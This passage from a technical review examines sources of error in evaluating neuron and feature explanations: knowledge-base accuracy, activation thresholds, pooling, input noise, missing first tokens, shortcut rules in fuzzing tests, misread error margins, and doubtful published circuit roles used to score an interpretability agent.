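The same language models did badly when Marchesin and colleagues used them instead of human annotators to label facts. DeepSeek-V3 labeled only 52% of the true DBpedia facts as true and 82% of the false ones as false. Its labels gave an estimated accuracy of 47% for DBpedia, compared with 85% from the human labels.

An estimate close to the truth can also be misleading. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, estimated 88% for NELL, only three points too low. But it accepted 57% of the false facts. The estimated accuracy is

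accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

which here is 0.91 × 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.57 = 0.88. The true facts that the model rejected roughly cancelled out the false facts that it accepted. Such a model would be a poor tool for finding the errors, even though it gets their number about right.

GPT-4o was not much better. But all these models date from 2024 or early 2025 and answered from memory. Current models that can look things up probably do considerably better, so the results are more useful as a warning about the method than as a measure of current performance.

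Newer tests often use artificial errors, which leaves the real error rate uncertain. *Schema-Aware Planning and Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Reliable Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (2026) tests a fact-checking system on sets of 500 true and 500 false statements. The researchers made the false statements by swapping one entity for another of the same type, and removed any that happened to be true. They caution that the scores do not estimate how common errors are in a real knowledge base.

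A test set that is half false also understates the problem of false alarms, which make up a larger share of flagged facts when errors are rare. The same happens with labels of rare concepts. In a knowledge base that is 95% accurate, a checker that is right about 95% of true facts and 95% of false ones would flag as many true facts as false ones. Artificial errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. The four models in Marchesin and colleagues' study rejected 77% to 94% of the false facts in a collection with generated errors, but 43% to 78% of those in NELL.

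### Published rates

| Knowledge base | Sample | Share correct | Who judged the facts | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YAGO2, general knowledge | 1,386 facts about 822 subjects | 99% | Crowd workers, for *KGEval* (2016) | Gao and colleagues, 2019 |
| NELL, sports | 1,860 facts about 817 subjects | 91% | Crowd workers, for *KGEval* (2016) | Gao and colleagues, 2019 |
| Films and television, from IMDb and Wikidata | 174 facts | 88%, with a margin of 5 points | Human annotators | Gao and colleagues, 2019 |
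| DBpedia, various topics | 9,344 facts about 2,936 subjects | 85% | Lay workers, with expert quality control | Marchesin and colleagues, 2026 |

In every row, an error is a stored fact that the judges considered false. The table is a poor ranking of the four sources because the samples differ so much in subject and age. The NELL figure, for instance, covers only sports. DBpedia has received particular attention. *Utility-Oriented Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation with Limited Annotations*, by Marchesin, Silvello and Alonso, studies it by combining sampling with active learning, a technique for choosing which items people should label next.

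Some of the lower accuracy figures in this literature come from deliberately corrupted data, so they don't reflect natural error rates. Marchesin and colleagues, for example, also used versions of YAGO whose facts they had corrupted to give accuracies of 75%, 50% and 25%.

Wikidata appears in the table only as one source for the film collection, so 88% is not a rate for Wikidata as a whole. The table also gives no rate for class relations, and there is little reason to expect the same rate for them. People usually check a fact about an individual against a source, whereas a class relation covers every member of a class, so one exception can make it false.

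Wikidata editors can also make the subtler mistake of confusing first-order and second-order classes. The members of a first-order class such as "skyscraper" are individual things, like the Empire State Building. The members of a second-order class such as "building type" are other classes, like "skyscraper". Wikidata uses "instance of" for membership and "subclass of" for the inclusion of one class in another. If an editor enters "skyscraper" as a subclass of "building type", it follows that the Empire State Building is a building type. Someone checking a sample quickly might well accept the link, because "a skyscraper is a building type" sounds natural. The audits in the table do not estimate how common these errors are.

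### The Wikipedia hierarchy used to label neurons

Dalal and colleagues used only the Wikipedia hierarchy as their knowledge base, so the relevant errors are false class relations, not false facts about people or places. Wikipedia's categories often group pages by topic instead of by kind, so a page about locks could sit under "Doors" although a lock is not a door. A hierarchy derived from these categories would contain such false relations unless its builders removed them.

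Errors accumulate along a chain of links. If each class link is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the probability that all five links in a chain are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If every superclass above a false link is also wrong, an image labeled with the lowest class in the chain receives on average 0.7 false superclasses out of five. For 95% of five-link chains to be entirely right, each link would have to be right about 99% of the time.

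A class can also have several parents, which increases the number of links above it. With 20 links, the chance that all are right falls to 36%. These figures assume that errors are independent, which is a simplification. If errors are concentrated in a few neglected parts of the hierarchy, more than 77% of five-link chains will be free of errors, and the faulty chains will tend to contain several false links each. A false link may also do no harm, because the image can belong to the higher class for another reason.

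General classes are therefore riskier explanations than specific ones. A label such as "infrastructure" might depend on several links between classes, whereas "crosswalk" needs none if an annotator wrote that word. False class relations probably have less effect on many of the labels in the earlier paper on this method, *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023), because those labels name specific objects, such as "night table" and "teapot".

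The exact-spelling rule keeps "door" from matching "floor", but it can still produce wrong matches because it cannot separate two meanings of one word. For example, a photograph of a building site might have the annotation "crane". If the hierarchy's class "crane" is the bird, the photograph also becomes an example of "bird", "vertebrate" and "animal". The annotation and the hierarchy are both correct, so separate audits of them would find no errors, yet a neuron that responds to building sites could end up with the explanation "animal".

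A wrong match also recurs in every image with that word, so the errors don't average out over a large dataset. One neuron in the 2023 paper has the label "footboard, chain", and "chain" can mean metal links or a group of shops. There is no evidence that the program chose the wrong meaning here, but a match in spelling would not have prevented that mistake.

Requiring identical spelling also leaves out correct labels. If annotators write "sofa" and the hierarchy contains only "couch", the image receives neither the class nor any of its superclasses. Looser matching would recover some of these labels but would add more false ones.

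In describing their method, Dalal and colleagues give no error rate for the hierarchy or the matching, and they refer to an earlier paper for the hierarchy itself. It is unclear whether anyone has audited this hierarchy, so its error rate is best treated as unknown. The method's own scores do not measure either error rate. In the 2023 paper, the chosen descriptions sorted more than 96% of the example images correctly for every active neuron, but they were checked against labels that came through the same hierarchy and matching.

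Auditing 203 class links would take about four hours if each link takes as long to check as a fact in Gao and colleagues' study. The auditor should sample links in proportion to the number of images that depend on them, because most of the 2 million classes have no connection to the dataset. The same methods work for matches. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) applies cluster and stratified sampling to a similar task, in which a program decides which knowledge base entry a name in a text refers to. Sampling may be unnecessary for object names, since each name needs only one check however many images contain it.

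## Errors in deciding when a unit is active

A score depends on two lists, the concept labels and the unit's activations. A network computes its activations exactly, but most scores need activation labels, which depend on the researcher's choices. The researcher has to set a threshold, decide what to do with weak activations, reduce many positions to one value, and pick the inputs. Reasonable researchers can choose differently, and often no fact would show who is right.

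### The threshold

The crosswalk neuron fires on 100 of 10,000 images. Suppose the threshold for firing is set at the top 1% of its activations. A stricter threshold, at the top 0.5%, keeps 50 of these images, and 48 of them show a crosswalk. A looser threshold, at the top 2%, adds 100 images to the original set. Of the added images, 16 show crosswalks with faded paint, and most of the other 84 show fences, shelves or staircases.

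| Threshold | Active images | Active images with a crosswalk | IoU with "crosswalk" | IoU with "horizontal lines" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5% | 50 | 48 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Top 1% | 100 | 80 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Top 2% | 200 | 96 | 0.47 | 0.73 |

The strict and loose thresholds give "crosswalk" the same IoU, but P(concept | active) is 0.96 and P(active | concept) is 0.48 under the strict threshold, and these values are swapped under the loose one. The last column assumes that 250 images have the label "horizontal lines", including every active image in the first two rows and 190 of the 200 in the third. At the top 2%, "horizontal lines" becomes the better explanation, although the activations and concept labels have not changed.

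Something similar happens in real networks. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, varied the threshold from the top 0.5% to the top 50% for 100 units of an image network. Their method explains a unit with a short logical formula of concepts, such as "black or blue or sky". As they loosened the threshold, colors became more common in the formulas and objects less common. Colors and objects cover similar areas on average, so the shift probably isn't just due to larger active regions favoring concepts that cover more of the image. They conclude that units respond to different concepts at different levels of activation.

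A threshold at a fixed percentage also limits the score a perfect unit can reach. If the unit is active on one share of the inputs and the concept is present in another, the IoU cannot exceed the smaller share divided by the larger. When the unit counts as active on the top 0.5% of inputs, a perfect detector of crosswalks, which appear in 1% of images, scores at most 0.5. For a concept present in 10% of images, the limit is 0.05. The same limit applies to pixels and probably explains part of why Network Dissection's scores are so low. In one layer that La Rosa and colleagues examined, Network Dissection's labels had an average IoU of 0.05, and most of them named whole scenes, which cover every pixel of an image.

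A researcher can avoid the limit by choosing the percentage to suit the task. Oikarinen and colleagues, for example, tuned it separately for each score they compared. Tuning the percentage, like proposing an explanation, should be done on inputs that are not used in the final test.

### Weak activations

A strict threshold treats a weak activation as if it were zero. To see what this discards, La Rosa and colleagues sorted each unit's nonzero activations into five ranges and searched for a formula for each range. In a network whose activations are never negative, the search returned a default formula for the weakest range in 93% of 128 units. Default formulas are mostly lists of colors, and the search also returns them for untrained networks, so finding one suggests that the unit detects nothing in particular at that level. The share fell to 37% in the second-weakest range and to 1% or less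 in the others.

Most of the middle of the activation scale seems to carry information that the usual threshold excludes. Weaker activations often matched general surroundings such as buildings or sky, and stronger ones matched specific objects. One unit matched windmills, closets and amusement parks at different activation levels. La Rosa and colleagues judged that about 85% of units responded to unrelated concepts somewhere on the scale, though they caution that this judgment is subjective. Earlier work that looked only at the highest activations had found 31%.

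Even the weakest activations affect the network's predictions, so a unit that counts as inactive may still be used. When La Rosa and colleagues masked the weakest range of activations, 9.7% of predictions changed, compared with 12.9% when they masked everything above the usual threshold. These figures are hard to compare directly because the ranges probably contain very different numbers of activations.

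In networks that allow negative activations, the default formulas cluster around zero, in the middle of the activation range. A strongly negative activation may then be as informative as a strongly positive one, but a single high threshold classifies it as inactive.

The correlation score doesn't use a threshold, but a few very strong activations can dominate it, so weak ones may have little effect.

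### From many positions to one label

A unit in an image model usually produces a grid of activations, one for each region of the image, and a unit in a language model produces one for each token (a word or part of a word). Labels often describe the whole image or passage. To compare the activations with such a label, the researcher has to pool them into one number, usually the maximum or the average.

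Two images can change order depending on whether a unit's activations are summarized by their maximum or their average. Suppose that, on a unit's 7 × 7 grid, a small crosswalk in the distance gives an activation of 10 at four positions and zero elsewhere, while a brick wall gives 1 at every position. The crosswalk ranks far higher by maximum (10 to 1), but the wall ranks slightly higher by average (1 to 0.82). Averaging therefore tends to favor textures and scenes over small objects, while using the maximum can cause an image to be counted as active because of one stray position.

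Network Dissection avoids pooling by comparing activations with labels pixel by pixel, but it first has to enlarge the activation grid to the size of the image. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, each position in a 7 × 7 grid covers 32 × 32 pixels. The enlarged activation is too smooth to follow the outline of a thin object, so even if a unit responds to every street light, its activation will overlap poorly with carefully outlined street lights.

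Under a common rule for text, a passage counts as active if any token in it activates the feature, so longer passages are more likely to count as active. If each token independently has a 1% chance of activating the feature, about 16% of 17-token passages are active, compared with 47% of 64-token passages and 72% of 127-token passages. Real activations come in clusters, so the increase would be smaller, but results from passages of different lengths are still not directly comparable.

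### Noise in the input

Changes to the input that are too small for a person to notice can also change an activation. In an early robustness test, *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) added random noise to the probing images of a scene-recognition network and explained its neurons again. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, or about 5 of the 255 brightness levels, changed the assigned concept of up to 28% of neurons in the deeper layers. The images look the same to a person even when the standard deviation is 0.05.

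The 28% figure is for MILAN, which writes free-text descriptions. The same noise changed only 6% of the concepts that Network Dissection assigned in the same layer.

| Noise (standard deviation) | Network Dissection, concepts changed | MILAN, descriptions changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 18.4% |
| 0.02 | 6.1% | 28.7% |
| 0.05 | 17.6% | 41.8% |

Network Dissection's figure is the better measure of how noise affects activation labels, because its concept labels stay fixed and only the activations can alter the result. MILAN's describing network also receives the noisy images, which may itself change the descriptions. Srivastava and colleagues counted a description as changed if its computed similarity to the original fell below a cutoff. They set the cutoff so that false alarms and misses were equally common in 500 pairs they judged by hand. The total number of changed descriptions should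 therefore be about right, though some individual neurons are misclassified.

The effect of noise depended strongly on depth. At a noise level of 0.02, Network Dissection assigned different concepts to about 1% of neurons one block earlier in the network and to none in the block before that. Deliberately designed changes to the probing data can alter explanations far more often than random noise can.

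Srivastava and colleagues studied two convolutional networks from the mid-2010s, so the percentages may not apply to current models. For language models, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) cites related work that found sparse-autoencoder features to be sensitive to small changes in the input.

### The choice of examples

The choice of inputs matters even when nobody alters them. Van der Ben and colleagues explained and scored sparse-autoencoder features from two language models, then repeated the process, changing one element at a time. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value near 1 means that features keep their scores across runs, while near 0 a feature's score in one run barely predicts its score in the next.

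When the activating examples were redrawn at random from the same collection of text, the intraclass correlation of simulation scores was about zero in both models. When only the explanation was reworded, it was 0.86 and 0.93. Detection scores, for which a model judges whether whole passages activate the feature, were also unstable when the examples were redrawn, with correlations of 0.18 and 0.07. Such scores are often used to compare types of sparse autoencoder, but differences between the types accounted for much less of the variation than the choices made in testing.

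Average scores can hide this problem. The smaller model's mean detection score varied only from 0.66 to 0.69 across four collections of text. But the ten features with the highest simulation or detection scores in one random draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance. A researcher who picks the "most interpretable" features for closer study may therefore be choosing largely at random.

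Some instability between collections is legitimate, since a feature for program code would rarely activate on Wikipedia text. That explanation works less well for the Pile and C4, two large collections of general web text, whose top-ten lists also overlapped no more than by chance. The exact figures are uncertain because the samples were fairly small, at 100 to 267 features per condition, and one model did all the scoring.

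There may also be too few examples to test rare features. Requiring exactly ten activating examples removed 51% of the larger model's features. The results of a study with such a rule apply mainly to features that fire often.

A pipeline can also reuse examples by accident. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports this error in delphi, an open-source program for explaining features. Delphi drew the explanation examples and the test examples with the same random seed, so 10 of each feature's 50 test examples had already been used to generate the explanation.

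### A missing first token

Many language models process text with a special beginning-of-sequence token in front of it. Leaving this token out can badly distort a sparse autoencoder's activations, even though the token has no meaning of its own.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) describes how early layers of language models write extremely large values at a few positions, often the first, largely regardless of the text. Later layers direct attention to those positions. A sparse autoencoder trained with the special token that starts the text learns to represent these large values as part of that token. When a text lacks the token, its first word takes on the large values instead, and the sparse autoencoder activates features unrelated to that word.

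Chen measured the effect in GPT-2 small. The first real token's vector was 29.4 times as long as the median vector, and this token received a median of 84% of the sparse autoencoder's total activation. When Chen recomputed published activations, their median correlation with the published values was 0.082 without the special token and 0.978 with it. An error like this would corrupt almost any later score, especially if the researcher takes the maximum activation over the passage, because the first word would then determine whether the passage counts as active.

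Ignoring the first position also solved the problem in GPT-2, where it restored the correlation to 0.985, but it may not be enough in other models. Delisle and Tan measured the share of variation in activations that lies along a single direction, since a high share is a sign of these large values. Leaving out the first position reduced that share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but it remained at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Preparing the text exactly as in training is safer.

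### High scores without the explanation

Decisions about what counts as active also affect the tests of an explanation, sometimes so much that the explanation is unnecessary. Chen showed this for two common tests:

- In simulation, the test in OpenAI's explain-and-simulate scoring, a model predicts each token's activation from the explanation.
- In fuzzing, a model reads the explanation and a passage with some tokens marked, then answers whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. In positive items, the marks are on tokens that activate the feature. In negative items, the feature does not fire and the marks are on arbitrary tokens.

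Chen scored fuzzing by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positive items accepted and the share of negative items rejected, so guessing gives 0.5.

The main data were 1,001 stored fuzzing tests of 500 random GPT-2 features from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features with their explanations. Almost all the passages were 17 tokens long. Neuronpedia had cut the activating passages around the strongest activation, which was on the center token in 91.3% of them. A rule that ignores the explanation and the words, and answers "yes" whenever the center token is marked, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models originally given these tests, mainly Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, averaged 0.838.

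Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the program's code. In positive items, the program marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum. In negative items, it marks a fixed number of tokens at random positions, but it reuses the same random seed for each one, so all of a feature's negative items have marks in the same places, which almost never include the center.

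Chen had to infer which version of the code had produced the tests, and a different seed would put the negative marks elsewhere. With those marks placed completely at random, the center rule's balanced accuracy falls to 0.880. This drop is expected because negative items average 3.6 marks among 17 tokens, so the center would have one about 21% of the time. The rule still averages higher than the language models, but it beat them in only 523 of the 1,001 tests, which could be chance.

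Another rule avoids this uncertainty by using only the number of marks. It answers "yes" if an item's number of marks differs from the number in the negative items, and it reached 0.969. The rule works because the program defines "active" in two ways. In positive items, the program marks only tokens above the 30% threshold. To set the number of marks in negative items, it counts every token with any activation in the positive items and rounds the average up. Negative items therefore have 3.6 marks on average, compared with 1.9 in positive items.

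How much a rule can gain from the marks alone depends on how differently they are distributed in the two kinds of item:

highest balanced accuracy = ½ × (1 + TV)

Here TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For example, if every negative item had four marks and only 6% of positive items did, a rule based on that difference would reach ½ × (1 + 0.94) = 0.97.

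Other pipelines had different shortcuts. Neuronpedia's passages for a Gemma model were 127 tokens long, with the strongest activation at any position, and the center rule fell to 0.552. But in a small set of 27 tests, the rule based on the number of marks reached 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models. OpenAI's simulation data mix top-activating passages with random ones but list each neuron's five top passages first. Predicting activity only on those five gave a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 did not see the order, so it could not have used this shortcut.

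The language models in the fuzzing tests may not have used the shortcuts either. On a subset of 50 features, each of three models accepted at least 9 of the 11 positive items with no mark at the center and rejected all 5 negative items with a mark there, but these are too few items to settle the question. The models also tended to do better on features where the number of marks was more informative, so they may have relied on that number.

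### Whether the shortcuts change the ranking of features

A shortcut that raised every feature's score equally would do little harm to comparisons between features. Chen tested whether the shortcut changes how features rank, using simulation scores from Jev, the classifier that returns probabilities instead of text. Jev scored 49 features on Neuronpedia's passages and on new 64-token passages in which the strongest activation could be anywhere. Before the analysis, Chen decided to report harm if the scores on Neuronpedia's passages followed the center rule's scores more closely than they followed the scores on the new passages.

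The test did not show that the shortcut reorders features. The rank correlation was 0.512 with the center rule and 0.732 with the new passages. This is fairly weak evidence that the rankings are safe, because it comes from one scorer and one sparse autoencoder. It also concerns simulation, whereas the 0.979 result concerns fuzzing. When Chen tried the same criterion on artificial rankings, it detected harm only once the shortcut's weight in the scores reached about 60%, so a smaller but still important effect could have gone unnoticed.

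Jev's average score fell from 0.478 on the old passages to 0.331 on the new ones, with lower scores for 44 of the 49 features. The two sets of passages also differed in length and in the proportion of random text, so the shortcut may account for only part of the drop.

Chen proposes reporting every result alongside the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation and the scorer's own result with a shuffled explanation, meaning one that belongs to another feature. A result counts as evidence for the explanation only if it beats the rule and the result with a shuffled explanation does not. Jev meets this standard on the new passages, where it scores 0.331, compared with 0.015 for the best fixed position and 0.013 for shuffled explanations. It does not meet the standard on the old passages, because the center rule alone scores about 0.72 there.

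Shuffling the explanations can overstate how much a model needs them, so it isn't a sufficient check by itself. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's passages to predict which tokens a unit fires on. The model kept only 31% of its score when the explanations were shuffled, but the same model trained without explanations reached 83% of the full score.

Better test items would remove some of the shortcuts. Cutting passages at random positions made the center rule useless in simulation, where it scored 0.003. For fuzzing, Chen proposes giving each negative item the marks of a randomly chosen positive item of the same length. Marks would then have the same distribution in positive and negative items, so any rule based only on the marks would have an expected balanced accuracy of 0.5. Chen derived this mathematically but did not build such a test.

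## When the test data or the accepted answer is wrong

Researchers check an explanation against something they already trust, such as images that show a concept or a published account of what a component does. If that material is wrong, a good explanation can fail the test and a bad one can pass. This has happened, or very likely happened, both in tests on images from a web search and in tests against published explanations.

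### Testing labels on images from a web search

In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) labeled the 64 neurons in the last hidden layer of a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets. For each neuron, they took the ADE20K images that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum and those that activated it to at most 20%. They then used concept induction to find a description that separated the two groups. This gave neuron 1 the label "cross_walk".

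To test a label, they searched Google Images for it, downloaded the top results, set a fifth of them aside and ran the rest through the network. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of its images activated the neuron above zero. The label "cross_walk" passed because 165 of its 186 images (88.7%) did so.

This rule uses only P(active | concept), so a neuron that fired on every image would pass it with any label. Neuron 1 was not penalized for also firing on 28.9% of the images found with other labels. A second test on the images set aside compared the two groups using the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two sets of values. Of the 20 neurons with confirmed labels, all but neuron 0, "building", had significantly higher activations on their own label's images than on the others. For "cross_walk", the mean activation was 4.17 on its own images and 0.67 on the rest.

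Both tests treat the search term as a concept label, and some of these labels were wrong. Dalal and colleagues looked at crosswalk images that had failed to activate neuron 1. One showed mostly sky and a sign, with no crosswalk on the ground, so its label was false and lowered the neuron's score. Most of the other failures they show were computer-generated pictures. Those labels may well be right, but the network was trained on photographs, so the failures are weak evidence of how it treats real crosswalks.

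Search terms, like prompts for generated images, also leave out some of what an image shows. The group also used "skyscraper" as a label, and a photograph found with that word would count as a non-building even though it shows a building. This may partly explain why "building" failed the second test.

### The same neurons on a second dataset

The follow-up paper, *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, measures the "error margin", which is the share of images without a neuron's concept that activate the neuron, or P(active | no concept). The researchers computed it on web images at four thresholds: any activation, and more than 20%, 40% or 60% of the neuron's maximum. They kept a label only if more than 80% of its own images activated the neuron or group of neurons.

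They then checked the margins on the 1,050 ADE20K images to which crowd workers had added missing labels. Five workers saw each image and ticked every concept that applied, and the workers were paid $875 in total. The list contained near-duplicates such as "road", "route" and "road and car", and the paper mentions no majority vote, so one worker's mistake may have become a label.

There were 132 tests, one for each of 33 concepts at each of four thresholds. A concept counted as confirmed at a threshold if a Mann–Whitney test found significantly lower activations on ADE20K images without the concept than on web images without it. A more direct check, using the paper's own rates, is whether the false-activation rate on ADE20K was higher than the margin from the web images.

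| Threshold (share of maximum activation) | Concepts confirmed, out of 33 | Confirmed concepts with a higher rate on ADE20K | All concepts with a higher rate on ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| Above 20% | 15 | 2 | 5 |
| Above 40% | 21 | 8 | 15 |
| Above 60% | 23 | 11 | 18 |

The number of confirmed concepts rises with the threshold, but so does the number of concepts that exceed their margin. At the 40% threshold, "cross_walk" counts as confirmed although its false-activation rate was 1.5% on web images and 9.8% on ADE20K. This is probably because the Mann–Whitney test compares the sizes of activations and does not directly account for the share above a threshold. A concept can also stay within its margin and not be confirmed. At the 20% threshold, the rate for "night_table" fell from 27.7% to 15.3%, yet it was not among the 15 confirmed concepts.

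The margins were fairly reliable at the two lower thresholds, where 28 of the 33 concepts stayed within them, but unreliable at the higher ones. Many of the differences at the 60% threshold are smaller than one percentage point and could be due to chance.

The researchers also tested all the confirmed concepts together and took the result as further support. But they had selected those concepts for showing a decrease, so a joint test was likely to find one. Even so, the p-value at the 60% threshold is 0.058 in the appendix, although the main text gives it as "<0.05".

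The paper's worked example is the label "buffet", which was not confirmed at any threshold. At the 20% threshold, neuron 62 fired on 12.4% of web images without a buffet and on 25.8% of ADE20K images not labeled "buffet". Missing labels in ADE20K probably explain little of this difference. To explain all of it, about 19% of the images without a "buffet" label would have to contain one, assuming the neuron fires on 84% of images with a buffet and 12.4% of those without. A more likely cause is that the two collections show different things. ADE20K consists of ordinary scenes, many of them interiors, whereas the web images came from searches for the other labels, such as "mountain" and "skyscraper". The search for "buffet" may also have returned the wrong kind of image, since the word can mean a sideboard or a meal.

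A later version of *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* acknowledges that neuron 62 behaved differently on the two datasets, but argues that such differences strengthen the findings because the overall results were still significant. That argument seems wrong for "buffet", because a margin that doubles on a new dataset can't serve as an upper limit there.

### Reading an error margin as the chance of a mistake

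The paper also draws a stronger conclusion from the margin. It says that if neuron 62 reaches 20% of its maximum on a new image, a buffet has been detected, and that the detection is "wrong in at most about 12.374% of cases". This confuses P(active | no concept) with P(no concept | active), which can differ greatly when the concept is rare.

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 images show a buffet and that the neuron fires on 84% of those.

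| | Buffet | No buffet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron fires | 84 | 1,225 | 1,309 |
| Neuron silent | 16 | 8,675 | 8,691 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The error margin is 1,225/9,900, or 12.4%, but 1,225 of the 1,309 detections (94%) are wrong. Assuming 84% is generous, because the paper's figure of 83.6% counts any activation above zero, and fewer buffet images would reach the 20% threshold. With the false-activation rate from ADE20K, 97% of detections would be wrong.

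The general formula is

P(no concept | active) = (1 − π)f / ((1 − π)f + πh)

where π is the prevalence, f is the error margin and h is the share of images with the concept that activate the neuron. With these values of f and h, the paper's reading is correct only if about 51% of images show a buffet. At a prevalence of 10%, 57% of detections would be wrong.

A stricter threshold helps only to a limited extent. At 60% of the maximum, the margin for "buffet" on web images is 0.8%. If 1% of images showed buffets, about half of the neuron's detections would be wrong even if it still fired on 84% of buffets, which is very unlikely.

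Requiring several neurons to fire together is more promising. Neuron 22 alone fired on 99.4% of skyscraper images and 54.9% of other images. Neurons 22, 26, 54 and 63 fired together on 80.6% of skyscraper images and 13.1% of the others. When only activations above 40% of each neuron's maximum were counted, the four fired together on just 0.015% of the others. That could make a very reliable detector, but the paper reports results on skyscraper images only for the lowest threshold, so it's unclear how many skyscrapers the 40% threshold would miss.

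The group built a tool that relies on this misreading. In *ConceptLens*, Dalal and Hitzler (2024) present a website where a user uploads a photograph and sees a bar chart of the concepts detected in it, each with its error margin. They describe a low margin as high confidence. A user who sees "12%" next to "buffet" would naturally conclude that there is an 88% chance of a buffet in the picture. To calculate the actual chance, the tool would also need data on how common buffets are in the kind of images people upload.

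### Computed descriptors instead of human labels

One way to avoid doubtful labels is to stop using human ones. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) takes this approach with networks that identify crops, weeds, flowers and plant diseases. Earlier work had found that such networks could often classify an image from a 20 × 20 pixel patch showing little but background. The paper examines what the networks' neurons respond to in these patches, which rarely contain an object that an annotator could name.

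For each patch, a program computed 338 numbers that describe its colors, edges, textures and shapes. The researchers divided each number's range into intervals and recorded which interval every patch fell into. Concept induction then looked for intervals that separated patches with strong activation from those with weak activation. A resulting description might be that a certain texture measure is between 0.105 and 0.150.

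They tested each description on the held-out 30% of patches. A pair of a neuron and a descriptor family counted as validated if the neuron's activations were significantly higher on patches that fitted the description and the difference was at least medium in size. Of 48,013 pairs tested, 13,164 (27.4%) passed. If no neuron were related to the descriptors, about 2,400 pairs would still reach significance at the 5% level. Without the size requirement, about 22,300 did, so chance can't explain most of the result.

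Computed descriptors remove several kinds of label error. A formula gives every patch a value, and always the same value for the same patch, so no annotator can overlook anything. The method doesn't need search terms, a Wikipedia hierarchy or a way to match words to classes. Counting missing statements as false is also safer than with objects in a photograph, because every patch has a complete set of measurements.

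The method also adds errors of its own, mostly because of the researchers' choices. The intervals run from the smallest value to the largest, so one extreme patch can push most of the others into a single interval. The researchers also used the held-out patches to set the intervals, which gives the search a little information about the test.

A language model, Claude Sonnet, decided which families of descriptors to test in which layers. It assigned edge measures and Gabor filters (which respond to stripes of a given width and direction) only to the middle layers. Those two families had the highest validation rates, at 64.5% and 60.9%, but the middle layers also had higher rates in general. The researchers point out that they cannot separate the effect of the descriptor family from the effect of the layer.

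The main drawback is that an exact label, such as an interval of a texture measure, can still mean very little to a person. A neuron that responds to bare soil could appear only as a detector of some texture. The vocabulary also has no terms for objects. Validation rates averaged 40.2% in the middle layers and 12.0% in the deepest ones, and the researchers suggest that deeper layers become more selective and specific to the task. If so, many deep neurons may respond to things that no descriptor measures. For one family of shape descriptors, the search returned only the class "Thing", which fits every patch, in all 7,759 runs that gave a result.

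### Published explanations as the right answer

Researchers have already published explanations for some components, and these can be used as the correct answers when testing an automated method. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent this way in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* and found several reasons to distrust the results.

Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, explains circuits, which are groups of components in a language model that together carry out a task. Most of the components are attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. The agent received 20 example prompts and a list of the circuit's components. For each component, it proposed hypotheses, chose experiments and revised its hypotheses based on the results, using 14 tool calls on average. An experiment could, for example, replace a head's output with its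 output on a different prompt to see how the model's prediction changed. Claude then grouped the components by function.

The published answers came from earlier studies of six tasks.

| Task | Model | What the model has to do | Components | Published roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | GPT-2 small | Complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | 18 | 6 |
| Indirect objects | Pythia-160M | The same | 14 | 7 |
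| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Give a war an end year later than its start year | 12 | 2 |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | Supply the third letter of an acronym | 8 | 3 |
| Colored objects | A larger GPT-2 | Name the color of an object mentioned earlier | 27 | 3 |
| Entity tracking | LLaMA-7B | Name the object in a given box | 64 | 4 |

A second model, GPT-5, judged each of the agent's explanations by choosing the published role that fitted it best. The agent scored a point if the original researchers had given the component that role. A separate measure compared the agent's groups with the published ones without using a judge.

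The agent scored fairly well on these measures but rarely matched the published answers completely. A simpler system, in which Claude saw a fixed set of experimental results and answered once, scored about as well. The agent therefore earned no extra credit for designing its own experiments and testing its hypotheses on new prompts.

### When the published role is doubtful

Some of the disagreements may have come from errors in the published answers. An earlier study had described head 2.6 of Pythia-160M (head 6 in layer 2) as a "previous-token" head, which copies information from the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues examined the head on 150 examples from the Pile, a collection of general text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

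With 150 examples, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the true share is probably below or close to half. That is still far more than one would expect if the head ignored position, so the published description has some basis. It also came from a study of indirect-object sentences, and the head may behave more regularly on those than on general text. "Previous-token head" seems more incomplete than false. But the judge only checks whether an explanation matches a published role, so an agent that correctly reported the irregular behavior could lose the point. The circuit has 14 heads, so one such case changes the score by about 7 percentage points.

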